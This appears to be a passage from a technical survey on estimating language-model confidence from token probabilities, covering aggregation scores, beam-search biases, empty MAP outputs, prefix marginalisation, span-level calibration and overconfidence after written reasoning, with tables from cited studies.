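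On 777 bugs from real projects, the minimum separated exact repairs from other outputs far better than the means did. The gap between the two groups' scores was 0.13 to 0.26 with the minimum, and 0.01 to 0.03 with the means for most models. Lin, Liu and colleagues then recalibrated every score by fitting a curve from scores to observed accuracy. For five of the 14 models, the arithmetic mean was so uninformative that the fitted curve gave nearly the same confidence to every output. The same happened with the geometric mean for three models, but never with the minimum, which had the lowest Brier score for every model. The lowest-K score usually fell in between. It is less sensitive to a single odd token, but it brings back some of the averaging.

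The result reversed when the task was to revise code in response to a reviewer's comment: the means ranked right and wrong outputs better than the minimum did. Lin, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the number of acceptable solutions. A warning that a cookie setting should be "true" leaves little choice, whereas a reviewer's request to rethink a design allows many good edits, so the probability is split among them. A low token probability then often means that there were several ways to continue, not that the model was likely to be wrong.

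*TRACE* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 scores on the same answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The tasks were questions about texts in several languages (MLQA), arithmetic word problems (SVAMP), trivia questions and TruthfulQA. Every score uses probabilities from the original generation or a beam search on the same prompt, without sampling more answers. The paper's own score, also called TRACE, is based on the observation that among answers with similar average uncertainty, those with a sharp local spike in uncertainty are wrong more often.

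TRACE uses both the probability of each chosen token and the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens. It adds the highest entropy in any short stretch of the answer, a position-dependent average of entropy, and a length-adjusted sum of the negative log probabilities. A second version, TRACE+, feeds a larger set of such features, including answer length, into a small model fitted on labelled examples. The table gives the AUROC on each task.

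| Score | MLQA | SVAMP | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.812 | 0.791 | 0.811 | 0.619 | 0.758 |
| Geometric mean | 0.694 | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.619 | 0.719 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.692 | 0.782 | 0.774 | 0.615 | 0.716 |
| Minimum | 0.741 | 0.745 | 0.795 | 0.585 | 0.717 |
| TRACE | 0.786 | 0.825 | 0.835 | 0.641 | 0.772 |
| TRACE+ | 0.803 | 0.864 | 0.847 | 0.654 | 0.792 |

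The minimum does better than the geometric mean on two tasks and worse on the other two, so its success with programs doesn't carry over to answers in general. The plain product, despite its faults, is the best of the four simple summaries, and a later section discusses why. TRACE improves on the product by only 0.014 on average and does worse on MLQA.

Length is useful information. When Xu and colleagues removed it from TRACE+, the average AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.757, about the level of the product. Among answers of similar length, TRACE+ still gave the best ranking, so it measures more than length. It detected some mistakes much better than others, with an AUROC of 0.93 for wrong numbers and 0.84 for wrong names, but only 0.61 for false factual claims. It would explain the low figure if a model can state a misconception without any spike in uncertainty, because reweighting the tokens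 can't reveal an error that doesn't affect their probabilities.

### Search favours overestimated outputs

Errors in token probabilities are more harmful when a decoder searches for probable outputs than when the output is fixed, because the probabilities then determine both the output and its score.

For example, in Kumar and Sarawagi's two-token translation from the first section, only the first token's probability in each product differs between their model and an ideal one.

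| Translation | Model | Ideal model |
|---|---|---|
| "That's awesome" (correct) | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| "It's ok" (wrong) | 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.364 | 0.3 × 0.91 = 0.273 |

The model still ranks the two opening tokens correctly, but the error of 0.1 raises the probability of "It's ok" by a third, enough to put the wrong translation first. Kumar and Sarawagi argue that a wider beam makes this more likely, because each additional partial output could have an overestimated probability and displace the best one. In their experiments, correcting the token probabilities reduced the loss of quality at large beam widths.

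Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. If several candidates are equally good and their scores contain random errors, the highest score probably belongs to a candidate whose error was positive. With normally distributed errors, the highest of four scores is too high by 1.03 standard deviations on average, and the highest of 16 by 1.77. The selected candidate's score is therefore biased upward even if the errors average zero over all candidates.

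Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, work out when this bias outweighs the benefit of searching. They assume one good candidate among $n$, with a true quality that exceeds that of the others by $\Delta$, and errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best score among the bad candidates rises by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$, so search should help only while this is less than $\Delta$. That gives a largest useful number of candidates,

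$$\hat{n} = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

If the good candidate's advantage equals the standard deviation of the errors, the limit is between two and three candidates. If the advantage is twice the standard deviation, the limit is about eight, and if it is three times the standard deviation, the limit is about 91. A slightly more accurate score can therefore allow a much wider search.

In the experiment, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters attempted 5,975 problems step by step. At a beam width of $k$, the search extended each of $k$ partial solutions in $k$ ways and kept the best $k$ of the $k^2$ candidates. One version ranked the candidates by perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Increasing the width from one to four left Qwen2.5's accuracy unchanged and lowered Llama 3.1's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. When a separate model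 trained to judge reasoning steps ranked the candidates instead, accuracy rose by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points, respectively.

These results fit the formula, but four beam widths are limited evidence for it. Bland or repetitive steps might also consistently get better perplexity scores, which would cause the same decline without any random error. Either way, generating more candidates and keeping the one with the highest length-normalised probability did not produce better answers.

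### When the most probable translation is empty

Beam search examines only a tiny part of the possible outputs. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, asked what a translation model would return if the search were perfect. Checking every output one by one is impossible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token translations than there are atoms in the observable universe. But adding a token always lowers a translation's probability, so once the search has one complete translation, it can drop any partial translation that is already less probable, along with all its continuations. This makes an exact search slow but feasible.

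The experiment used 2,169 English sentences for translation into German. BLEU measures translation quality by scoring overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100.

| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable output | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the token that marks the end. This was true of almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. A larger model still gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8 percent of sentences. The ordinary decoders produced usable translations because their search missed the most probable output. This also makes sequence probability a poor confidence score, because when the empty translation is the most probable, any threshold low enough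 to accept the good translation would also accept the empty one.

An empty translation can score higher than a full one even when its probability is low. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) gives typical figures for one model. The empty translation had a log probability of −8.94, or a probability of about one in 7,600. A normal translation averaged −0.40 per token, which adds up to −8.0 for 20 tokens and −9.2 for 23. The empty translation therefore scores lower than a 20-token sentence but higher than a 23-token one, although the average log probability per token is the same in both sentences.

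Better calibration of the top token does not solve this. Label smoothing tends to improve the ECE of translation models, but *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) found that it usually increased the share of cases in which the empty string was more probable than the beam search output. The ECE checks only the most probable token at each position, so it does not measure the small probability of stopping immediately, which determines how probable the empty translation is.

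Stahlberg and Byrne attribute this to a failure of the model. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that the same thing can happen with a perfect model. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training examples contain one of 10 equally common useless outputs instead. Each good translation then has a probability of $(1-\epsilon)/20$ and each useless output $\epsilon/10$, so a useless output is the most probable only if more than a third of the data is bad. But if the task is to write the abstract of a scientific paper and there are $2^{100}$ good versions, one bad example in a trillion is enough to make a useless output the most probable. Sampling from the model would almost never produce a useless output, yet the model would be correct to give each one a higher probability than any single good abstract.

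This explains why long sentences are the most affected, since they have more valid translations. It also fits a finding by Yoshida and colleagues that, as sentences got longer, the probability of the empty translation fell more slowly than that of each good translation. Their argument shows that an empty top output doesn't prove a model has made an error, though real models may still have errors.

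Comparing outputs of the same length avoids much of this problem. Stahlberg and Byrne forced exact search to match the length of the beam search output, which was practical for roughly half of the sentences. On those sentences, both methods scored 37.0 BLEU. Exact search scored 37.9 when it had to match the length of the reference translation instead. Dividing the log probability by the length helped less, raising exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, still below beam search. Dividing by length also can't protect against bad outputs of normal length, such as a copy of the source sentence.

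The problem persisted in larger language models. Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on 1,000 instructions with LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, and found that the most probable response was empty for 70.7 percent of them. The figure was 16 percent for Alpaca and 7.7 percent for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA-7B further trained on full responses to users. Some of the other top responses were also useless. Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt, and Alpaca's was a marker meaning "no output" for 46 of the instructions. When LLaMA's top response was not empty, the instruction usually asked for a fact with a single answer. Sequence probability is therefore less misleading for short factual answers than for open-ended writing.

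All three are small models by current standards, and a conversational system that samples its replies would rarely produce these outputs. Moderate search also remains useful in translation. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) reports that systems built on large language models consistently translated better with a beam width of five than with sampling. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), a width of seven improved translation from English into roughly half of 124 languages.

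## Why does the top candidate's probability hide the model's uncertainty?

Often only one part of an output matters, such as the year in the twenty-token answer above. That part's token probability depends on the text the decoder has already generated, so using it as a confidence score doesn't show whether the decoder could easily have generated something else first.

### Adding up over prefixes

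Suppose someone asks a model who was president of the United States when the Brooklyn Bridge opened. The bridge opened in 1883, under Chester Arthur. In this made-up example, the model writes the year before the name. It produces "It opened in 1883, under" with probability 0.55 and "It opened in 1885, under" with probability 0.45. After the 1883 prefix, it gives Arthur 0.98 and Grover Cleveland 0.02. After the 1885 prefix, it gives Arthur 0.10 and Cleveland 0.90, because Cleveland took office in March 1885.

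Greedy decoding produces 1883 and then Arthur, so the reported score is 0.98. But the model's total probability of naming Arthur is

$$0.55 \times 0.98 + 0.45 \times 0.10 \approx 0.58.$$

In general, for an answer $a$ to a question $x$,

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, z),$$

where $z$ runs over every prefix the model could write before the answer. The decoder picks one prefix, $z^*$, and the usual score is $P(a \mid x, z^*)$. That is a piece of one term in the sum, without its weight.

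If the system samples its answers, it will write 1885 in about 45 of 100 runs and then usually name Cleveland, with a score of 0.90. Two runs can therefore name different presidents, each with a score of at least 0.90, although the total probabilities are 0.58 for Arthur and 0.42 for Cleveland.

In text that says the bridge opened in 1883, "Arthur" should be nearly certain to follow, so the 0.98 isn't a calibration error at the token level. The model was uncertain about the year, but by the time it reaches the name, the year is part of the input. The same thing happens when a model writes out reasoning before an answer, except that the answer's probability then depends on a much longer prefix.

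The top candidate alone isn't enough to determine how much uncertainty its score leaves out. Suppose the other prefix, with probability 0.45, had been "The bridge opened in 1883, under", followed by Arthur at 0.98. The total for Arthur would then be 0.98 instead of 0.58, but the top candidate and its token probabilities would be the same. Those probabilities only narrow the total to between 0.55 × 0.98 ≈ 0.54 and 0.54 + 0.45 = 0.99. The lower limit is the sequence probability, which is reduced by doubt about the year but would be reduced just as much by a harmless difference in wording.

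### Token-level and sequence-level uncertainty

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, give a general framework for this problem. They measure uncertainty by entropy, either for the next token after a given prefix or for the whole output:

$$H(y \mid x) = -\sum_y P(y \mid x) \ln P(y \mid x).$$

By the chain rule for entropy, the entropy of the whole output equals the sum of the token entropies along an output, averaged over the outputs the model might write. In the bridge example, the entropy is 0.69 at the year. At the name, it is 0.10 after 1883 and 0.33 after 1885. Weighting the name entropies by the probability of each year gives a total of 0.69 + 0.55 × 0.10 + 0.45 × 0.33 ≈ 0.89, about nine times the 0.10 at the name in the top candidate.

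A real model has too many possible outputs to add up, so Malinin and Gales approximate the sum with the candidates from a beam search. Beam search lists each candidate once, however probable it is, so each needs a weight:

$$\pi_b = \frac{P(y_b \mid x)^{1/T}}{\sum_k P(y_k \mid x)^{1/T}}.$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, as in sampling, and a higher one makes the weights more equal.

Malinin and Gales combined the predictions of ten translation models, trained from different random starting points, and tested whether entropy could flag unfamiliar input. For transcribed speech, using five candidates instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.741. Most of the gains from extra candidates were small. When an English–German system received sentences already in German, the AUROC was 0.287 with one candidate and 0.349 with five, both worse than guessing. The models copied the input with high confidence,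 so the entropy was lower than for ordinary English. Adding up outputs, like reweighting tokens, doesn't help when a model is confidently wrong. A measure of how much the ten models disagreed had an AUROC of 0.892 with five candidates.

Taking more of the distribution into account can even make a confidence score worse. Malinin and Gales also tried to find bad translations by discarding the most uncertain ones first. They measured success with the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. For English–German, the ratio was 0.458 when they used the probabilities of the tokens in the top candidate and 0.281 when they used the entropies at the same positions. They explain that entropy also depends on tokens the model didn't write, which matter less for judging the translation it wrote. A confidence score for one answer therefore needs to reflect whether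 the other candidates give the same answer, not just how varied they are.

### Confidence in labelled phrases

*How Does Beam Search improve Span-Level Confidence Estimation in Generative Sequence Labeling?* (Hashimoto, Naim and Raman, 2024) estimates confidence for models that find and classify phrases in a sentence. In "FIFA World Cup 2022 in Qatar", for example, the model should label "World Cup" as an event and "Qatar" as a country. The paper calls each phrase, together with its label and position, a span. A search engine could act on the spans with high confidence and ask the user about the others.

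Their model, the base version of Google's mT5, writes the labels as text from left to right, so every span after the first has a prefix of earlier labels. They compare three scores for a span $s$. The span probability is the usual one, the product of the span's token probabilities in the top candidate:

$$c_{\text{span}}(s) = P(s \mid x, z^*).$$

The aggregated span probability averages over the set $Z$ of different prefixes found among the beam search candidates:

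$$c_{\text{agg-span}}(s) = \frac{\sum_{z \in Z} P(z \mid x)\, P(s \mid x, z)}{\sum_{z \in Z} P(z \mid x)}.$$

The aggregated sequence probability uses the $k$ complete candidates $y^{(1)}, \ldots, y^{(k)}$. It adds up the probabilities of those that contain the span and divides by the total for all of them:

$$c_{\text{agg-seq}}(s) = \frac{\sum_{j:\, s \in y^{(j)}} P(y^{(j)} \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} P(y^{(j)} \mid x)}.$$

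In the bridge example, the two most probable outputs are 1883 with Arthur (0.539) and 1885 with Cleveland (0.405). If the name is the span, Arthur's aggregated sequence probability is 0.539 / 0.944 ≈ 0.57, close to the exact total of 0.58.

Hashimoto and colleagues trained the model separately on six datasets and averaged five runs on each. A span counted as correct only if its position, wording and label all matched the human annotation. The table gives the ECE on labelled spans, excluding words the model marked as having no label. The first two scores and the first column for the aggregated sequence probability use five candidates.

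| Dataset | Span | Aggregated span | Aggregated sequence, 5 candidates | Aggregated sequence, 10 candidates | Adaptive, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS (travel requests) | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.016 |
| SNIPS (virtual assistant) | 0.039 | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.059 | 0.028 |
| mTOP (voice assistant) | 0.062 | 0.060 | 0.041 | 0.068 | 0.022 |
| MIT-R (restaurant queries) | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
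| NER (names in news) | 0.075 | 0.074 | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.026 |
| CHUNK (grammatical phrases) | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.022 |

With five candidates, the aggregated sequence probability cut the error on MIT-R from 0.119 to 0.023 and lowered it on four other datasets. On SNIPS, the error did not change for labelled spans, but it rose from 0.018 to 0.023 when unlabelled words were included.

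Oddly, the aggregated span probability in the table never improved the ECE by more than 0.002, although it is the most direct estimate of the sum over prefixes. Yet Hashimoto and colleagues show that with enough candidates both aggregated scores should approach the same total. Ten candidates also did surprisingly worse than five on every dataset, and worse than the plain span probability on SNIPS and mTOP, although a longer list should give a better estimate of the sum.

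Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that a long list makes little sense for a sentence with only a few labelled phrases. Their adaptive version keeps

$$k' = \max(2, \min(a + b, k))$$

candidates, where $a$ is the number of labelled spans in the top candidate and $b$ is a constant. It gave the lowest error on every dataset except CHUNK. But they chose $b$ with labelled validation data, 3 for MIT-R and 1 for the others, so this version includes a little recalibration. The plain span probability had no such adjustment.

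### A wrong span with two different scores

One of their examples helps to explain the odd results. For the query "do you have listings of diners in the area", the model correctly labelled "diners" as a cuisine, but it labelled "in the area" as a location where the annotators had marked only "area". The wrong span had a span probability of 0.87, an aggregated span probability of 0.86 and an aggregated sequence probability of 0.63. Including the other candidates seems to have revealed uncertainty that the top candidate's probability hid.

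However, the 0.87 and the 0.63 can't both come from the model's own probabilities. Four of the five candidates share a prefix that ends by labelling "diners" as a cuisine. After that prefix, "in the area" has a probability of 0.87, so all the alternatives together have at most 0.13. The fifth candidate has a different prefix but also labels "in the area" as a location. The aggregated sequence probability should therefore be at least 0.87, assuming the model is nearly certain to stop after labelling the last word.

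The likely explanation is a length penalty. The experiments used T5X, a Google software library whose beam search does not return plain log probabilities. By default, it divides the log probability of an output with $L$ tokens by

$$\left(\frac{5 + L}{6}\right)^{0.6}.$$

T5X's *Decoding* page describes this as a penalty on short outputs. The appendix to the labelling study names T5X but doesn't mention the penalty. The output format comes from *Transforming Sequence Tagging Into A Seq2Seq Task* (2022) and represents each input word with a marker token followed by a label. The nine-word query would need about 20 tokens, so the divisor would be about 2.35. Dividing a log probability by 2.35 has the same effect as applying a temperature of 2.35 to the whole sequence, so it makes the candidates' weights more equal.

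The probabilities in the next table are hypothetical, but they fit the published span probability. With the T5X penalty, they also reproduce the published 0.63 for "in the area" and 0.93 for "diners".

| Candidate's labels | Probability | Share of list | After the penalty | Share of list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "diners" cuisine, "in the area" location | 0.82 | 87.4% | 0.92 | 56% |
| "diners" cuisine, "area" location (correct) | 0.10 | 10.7% | 0.38 | 23% |
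| "diners" cuisine, "in" and "area" separate locations | 0.008 | 0.9% | 0.13 | 8% |
| "diners" unlabelled, "in the area" location | 0.006 | 0.6% | 0.11 | 7% |
| "diners" cuisine, no location | 0.0045 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 6% |

The first and fourth candidates contain the wrong span. Their shares add up to 88 percent without the penalty and 63 percent with it.

*GROOT* (Hashimoto and Raman, 2022), an earlier paper with the same model, software and number of candidates, supports this explanation. It lists the five best outputs for the request "book seven in neighboring moorpark", with a negative log-likelihood for each. Converted to probabilities, these are 0.81, 0.57, 0.27, 0.24 and 0.15. They add up to 2.04, but the probabilities of different outputs from one model can't total more than 1. If the listed values are the original negative log-likelihoods divided by 2.35, the original probabilities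 add up to 0.96.

The penalty would also explain why using ten candidates gave worse results than using five. After the penalty, a candidate with a probability of 0.001 has a score of 0.053. If five such candidates were added to the "in the area" list and none contained that span, the span's score would fall from 0.63 to 0.54. Without the penalty, it would fall by less than 0.01. Lower-ranked candidates are often poor. On SNIPS, Hashimoto and Raman scored outputs from −8 for completely wrong labels to 5 for perfect ones. The top candidate averaged 4.07, but the average across all five was −0.02.

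The drop from 0.119 to 0.023 on MIT-R probably combines two effects, summing over candidates and flattening their probabilities, and the flattening would reduce overconfidence by itself. Rerunning the experiment without the penalty would separate them. The aggregated span probability changed only slightly, which suggests that the sum contributed little. That isn't evidence against the argument about prefixes, because the prefix in this example had a probability of about 0.94, with each earlier span at 0.99. The sum matters most when an earlier choice is uncertain and the answer depends on it, as with the year in the bridge example.

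### What a list of candidates leaves out

Dividing by the total for the list also makes the aggregated sequence probability depend on which outputs are on the list. If there is only one candidate, the score is always 1.0, whatever the model's probabilities.

Suppose the model in the bridge example can phrase the 1883 prefix in two ways, with a probability of 0.275 each, and the 1885 prefix in ten ways, with a probability of 0.045 each. The total for Arthur is still 0.58. But the four most probable outputs are two that name Arthur, at about 0.27 each, and two that name Cleveland, at about 0.04 each, so Arthur's share of their combined probability is 0.87. These four leave out eight of the 1885 phrasings, and the two that name Arthur are near-duplicates.

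The four outputs' probabilities add up to only 0.62, so the list leaves out 0.38 of the model's probability. The true total for Arthur must lie between 0.54, the part already found, and 0.92. Reporting the missing probability alongside the score of 0.87 would warn readers how little that score means, and it requires no extra model runs. Calculating the missing probability requires the original probabilities, since scores with a length penalty can add up to more than one.

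Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, work out when a beam search list gives a better estimate than random samples. Their score is the average difference in meaning between the model's answer and its alternatives, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the list holds a share $m$ of the total probability, the error is

$$(1 - m)\,|d_{\text{in}} - d_{\text{out}}|,$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the average differences for outputs on and off the list. With $M$ random samples, the typical error is $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences and can't exceed 0.5. In the worst case for both methods, the list is better if

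$$m > 1 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{M}}.$$

For ten candidates, the list must hold more than 84.2 percent of the probability. Only 22.7 percent of 2,000 trivia questions met this condition with Gemma 3 4B, a small base model. The condition is stricter than necessary, because a list can leave out a lot of the probability and still be accurate if the missing outputs resemble the ones it contains.

In practice, beam search did somewhat better than sampling. It improved this score's average prediction–rejection ratio across six question-answering datasets for all six models, by 0.001 to 0.046. The advantage was clearest for answers of two to four tokens, where 30 to 50 percent of random samples repeated an earlier one, and it disappeared at about seven tokens. As expected, beam search failed with a single candidate, because it compared the greedy answer with itself and nearly every answer seemed certain.

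The best weights for the candidates also depend on the task. When Fadeeva and colleagues weighted all ten candidates equally instead of by probability, the ratio for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.623 to 0.668 on trivia questions but fell from 0.502 to 0.470 on questions about a given text. Malinin and Gales had similarly found that a temperature of 10 worked better for translation, where many outputs can be right, and a temperature of 1 for speech recognition, where only one transcript is correct.

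In tests by Fadeeva and colleagues, forcing candidates to differ to avoid near-duplicates generally did no better than plain beam search. Candidates with different wording can still give the same answer, and detecting this requires grouping outputs by meaning. To account for the probability of outputs missing from the list, the researchers also combined beam search with random sampling. This method keeps the first few beam search candidates at their original probabilities, draws the rest at random from outputs not on the list, and divides the remaining probability equally among these samples. It gave some of the best results, but the right number of beam search candidates varied by model and dataset.

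## Why do answer probabilities approach one after written reasoning?

Many language models write their reasoning before they answer. This often makes the answer more accurate, but it also moves the model's uncertainty from the answer to the reasoning before it. Suppose a model is asked how many pencils a shop has left after it starts with 3 boxes of 12 and sells 5. The correct answer is 31, but the model writes "3 × 12 = 38, and 38 − 5 = 33. The answer is 33." For the first product, it gave "36" a probability of 0.90 and "38" a probability of 0.10, and sampling happened to pick "38". The subtraction that follows is correct, and the last sentence only has to repeat its result, so the final "33" might have a probability of 0.99.

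That 0.99 is the answer-token probability, the probability of the tokens that state the final answer, given everything written before them. It measures how well the answer agrees with the reasoning, so a wrong answer can be just as probable if it agrees with wrong reasoning. As in the Brooklyn Bridge example, the score is calculated for only one prefix, which here includes the reasoning, and most of the uncertainty is about which prefix the model writes.

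### Evidence that the answer copies the reasoning

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, tested this by swapping the reasoning. Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, answered commonsense multiple-choice questions and classified messages as safe or unsafe. When a model had chosen an option with a probability near one, the researchers replaced its reasoning with reasoning it had written for a different question, which had led to a different option. The models switched to that option in 92 to 100 percent of cases, again with a probability close to one. If the probability reflected whether the reasoning was sound, it should have dropped, because the new reasoning was about another question.

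Smaller changes to the reasoning can also alter the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) replaced an intermediate result in a multiplication with a random number, and the final result often changed to match. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that altering the internal activations at key reasoning tokens could change the answer in small versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

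A model often seems to settle on its answer long before stating it. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) compared trial answers from each step of the reasoning with the final answer. In five reasoning models, 41 to 52 percent of the reasoning tokens came after the first trial answer that matched the final one. Some of those first matches may have been temporary, so the models may sometimes have settled later than these figures suggest.

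In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They call the effect "implicit answer conditioning". On visual mathematics problems, the probability of the eventual answer rose over the course of the reasoning at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length doesn't explain the rise.

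They also hid every mention of the answer in the reasoning and recalculated the answer's probability. The test used Qwen3-VL-8B and only cases where the reasoning mentioned the answer. The table shows how well the probability ranked answers, measured by the prediction–rejection ratio from the previous section (0 for a random order, 1 for a perfect one).

| Text before the answer | General image questions | Visual mathematics |
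|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Reasoning | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Reasoning with the answer hidden | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Reasoning with random tokens hidden | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On general questions, hiding the answer restored nearly all of the lost ranking quality. It helped much less in mathematics, where the other steps may imply the result without stating it. The poor result from hiding random tokens suggests that hiding tokens also damages a calculation. In another test, Welch and colleagues asked a model to reason and answer again with its earlier answers still in the conversation. After one more round, the probability of its answer was almost exactly one.

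Reasoning can also help a model solve a problem, so some of the added confidence may be justified. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, separated the two effects by asking seven models the MMLU exam questions with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option for every model. The increase was larger for wrong choices than for right ones, though wrong choices also had more room to rise. The ECE of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.11 to 0.28, while that of GPT-4o fell from 0.13 to 0.11, as reasoning made its answers more accurate.

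Fu and colleagues then kept only the questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning. Its accuracy on these is the same in both cases, so reasoning can't justify any extra confidence on average. The expected calibration error rose for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. But the probabilities still held some information. In one example, a model assigned a probability of 94 percent to an option it reached through a coherent but wrong argument, compared with over 99 percent after correct reasoning.

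### Scores from the answer and from the full text

Ma and colleagues tested whether the token probabilities of the reasoning give a better confidence score. Five open models solved arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, SVAMP and GSMHard (a version of GSM8K with larger numbers). For each response, the researchers took the geometric or arithmetic mean of the token probabilities, over either the answer alone or the full text. The table gives the ECE on two of the three datasets. The answer-token column uses the arithmetic mean, but using the geometric mean changes the ECE by at most 0.007.

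| Model | Dataset | Error rate | ECE, answer tokens | ECE, full text, geometric | ECE, full text, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.117 | 0.053 |
| | GSMHard | 0.650 | 0.622 | 0.320 | 0.457 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 0.225 | 0.218 | 0.092 | 0.124 |
| | GSMHard | 0.742 | 0.725 | 0.597 | 0.636 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled) | GSM8K | 0.350 | 0.304 | 0.219 | 0.253 |
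| | GSMHard | 0.680 | 0.637 | 0.556 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | GSM8K | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| | GSMHard | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.128 | 0.144 |
| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.028 | 0.035 |
| | GSMHard | 0.299 | 0.298 | 0.256 | 0.266 |

Llama 3.1 8B answered 35 percent of GSMHard questions correctly, but its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.622 implies an average answer-token score of about 0.97. Using the geometric mean of token probabilities over the full text instead reduced the ECE to 0.320. This reduction is well outside the margin of error, but for some other models the two methods' intervals overlap.

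On SVAMP, however, the geometric mean over the full text was no better than the answer tokens for Llama 3.1 8B (0.170 against 0.169) and slightly worse for Qwen3 8B (0.033 against 0.028). The DeepSeek results may exaggerate the model's overconfidence. Ma and colleagues attribute its low accuracy mainly to an unfamiliar answer format, and a correct number in the wrong format could count as an error.

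### When the ECE equals the error rate

For the two Qwen3 models, the ECE from answer tokens is almost identical to the error rate. A score stuck at one produces exactly this result. All answers then fall into one bin with an average confidence of 1, so

$$\text{ECE} = |\text{accuracy} - 1| = \text{error rate}.$$

If a model gave every answer a probability of one, its Brier score would equal its error rate, as would its expected calibration error (ECE), because each wrong answer would add 1 to the Brier total and each right answer 0. Qwen3 8B has an accuracy of 0.810 on GSMHard, and its ECE, Brier score and largest gap in any bin are all 0.190. Its scores must have averaged above 0.999 for both right and wrong answers.

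When the score is always near one, the ECE depends only on how hard the questions are. On SVAMP, Qwen3 8B had an ECE of 0.028, lower than that of any base model in the earlier MMLU table, because it got 97.2 percent of the questions right. On the harder GSMHard problems, its ECE was 0.190, with no change in the scores. Reporting the error rate next to the ECE helps show this. If the two match and the scores are high, the score probably carries almost no information.

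Training can lower the ECE in the same way. Yaldiz and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B with rewards for correct answers. On commonsense questions, its accuracy rose from 67.5 to 73.7 percent and its ECE fell from 29.9 to 24.4 percent. Its average confidence, calculated by adding accuracy and ECE, was about 97.4 percent before training and 98.1 percent after, so the ECE fell only because the model made fewer mistakes.

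A constant score equal to the accuracy $a$ has an ECE of zero, as in the first section's example, and a Brier score of $a(1-a)$. On GSM8K, the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities over the full text gave Qwen3 8B an ECE of 0.006, because the typical token probability happened to be close to the model's accuracy of 0.958. But its Brier score was 0.039, barely better than the 0.040 from giving every answer a score of 0.958. The full-text mean was more informative for Llama 3.1 8B, also on GSM8K, with a Brier score of 0.131 compared with 0.145 for a constant score.

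### Why the full text helps, and where it fails

In the pencil example, the low probability of "38" is the only sign of the error. Suppose the response has 25 tokens, and every token except the first product has a probability of 0.99. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.90 if the model writes "38" and 0.99 if it writes "36". The answer-token probability is 0.99 in both cases.

Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in real responses when they plotted the running average of token probabilities for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. The averages for correct and incorrect responses started out the same, partly because many responses open with similar phrases. The average then tended to rise in correct responses and fall in incorrect ones. The differences at single tokens were small, but they added up over the text. On GSMHard, the geometric mean, which is more sensitive to improbable tokens,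 had a lower expected calibration error than the arithmetic mean for all five models. This suggests that occasional improbable steps are useful evidence of a mistake.

The geometric mean of the token probabilities falls much less than accuracy when the questions get harder. For Llama 3.2 3B, it averaged about 0.87 on GSM8K and 0.86 on GSMHard, assuming it overstated accuracy throughout, while accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.26. A model can write a wrong calculation fluently, and most of the other tokens are ordinary wording that remains easy to predict. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) also found token-based scores above 0.8 whether or not the final answer was correct.

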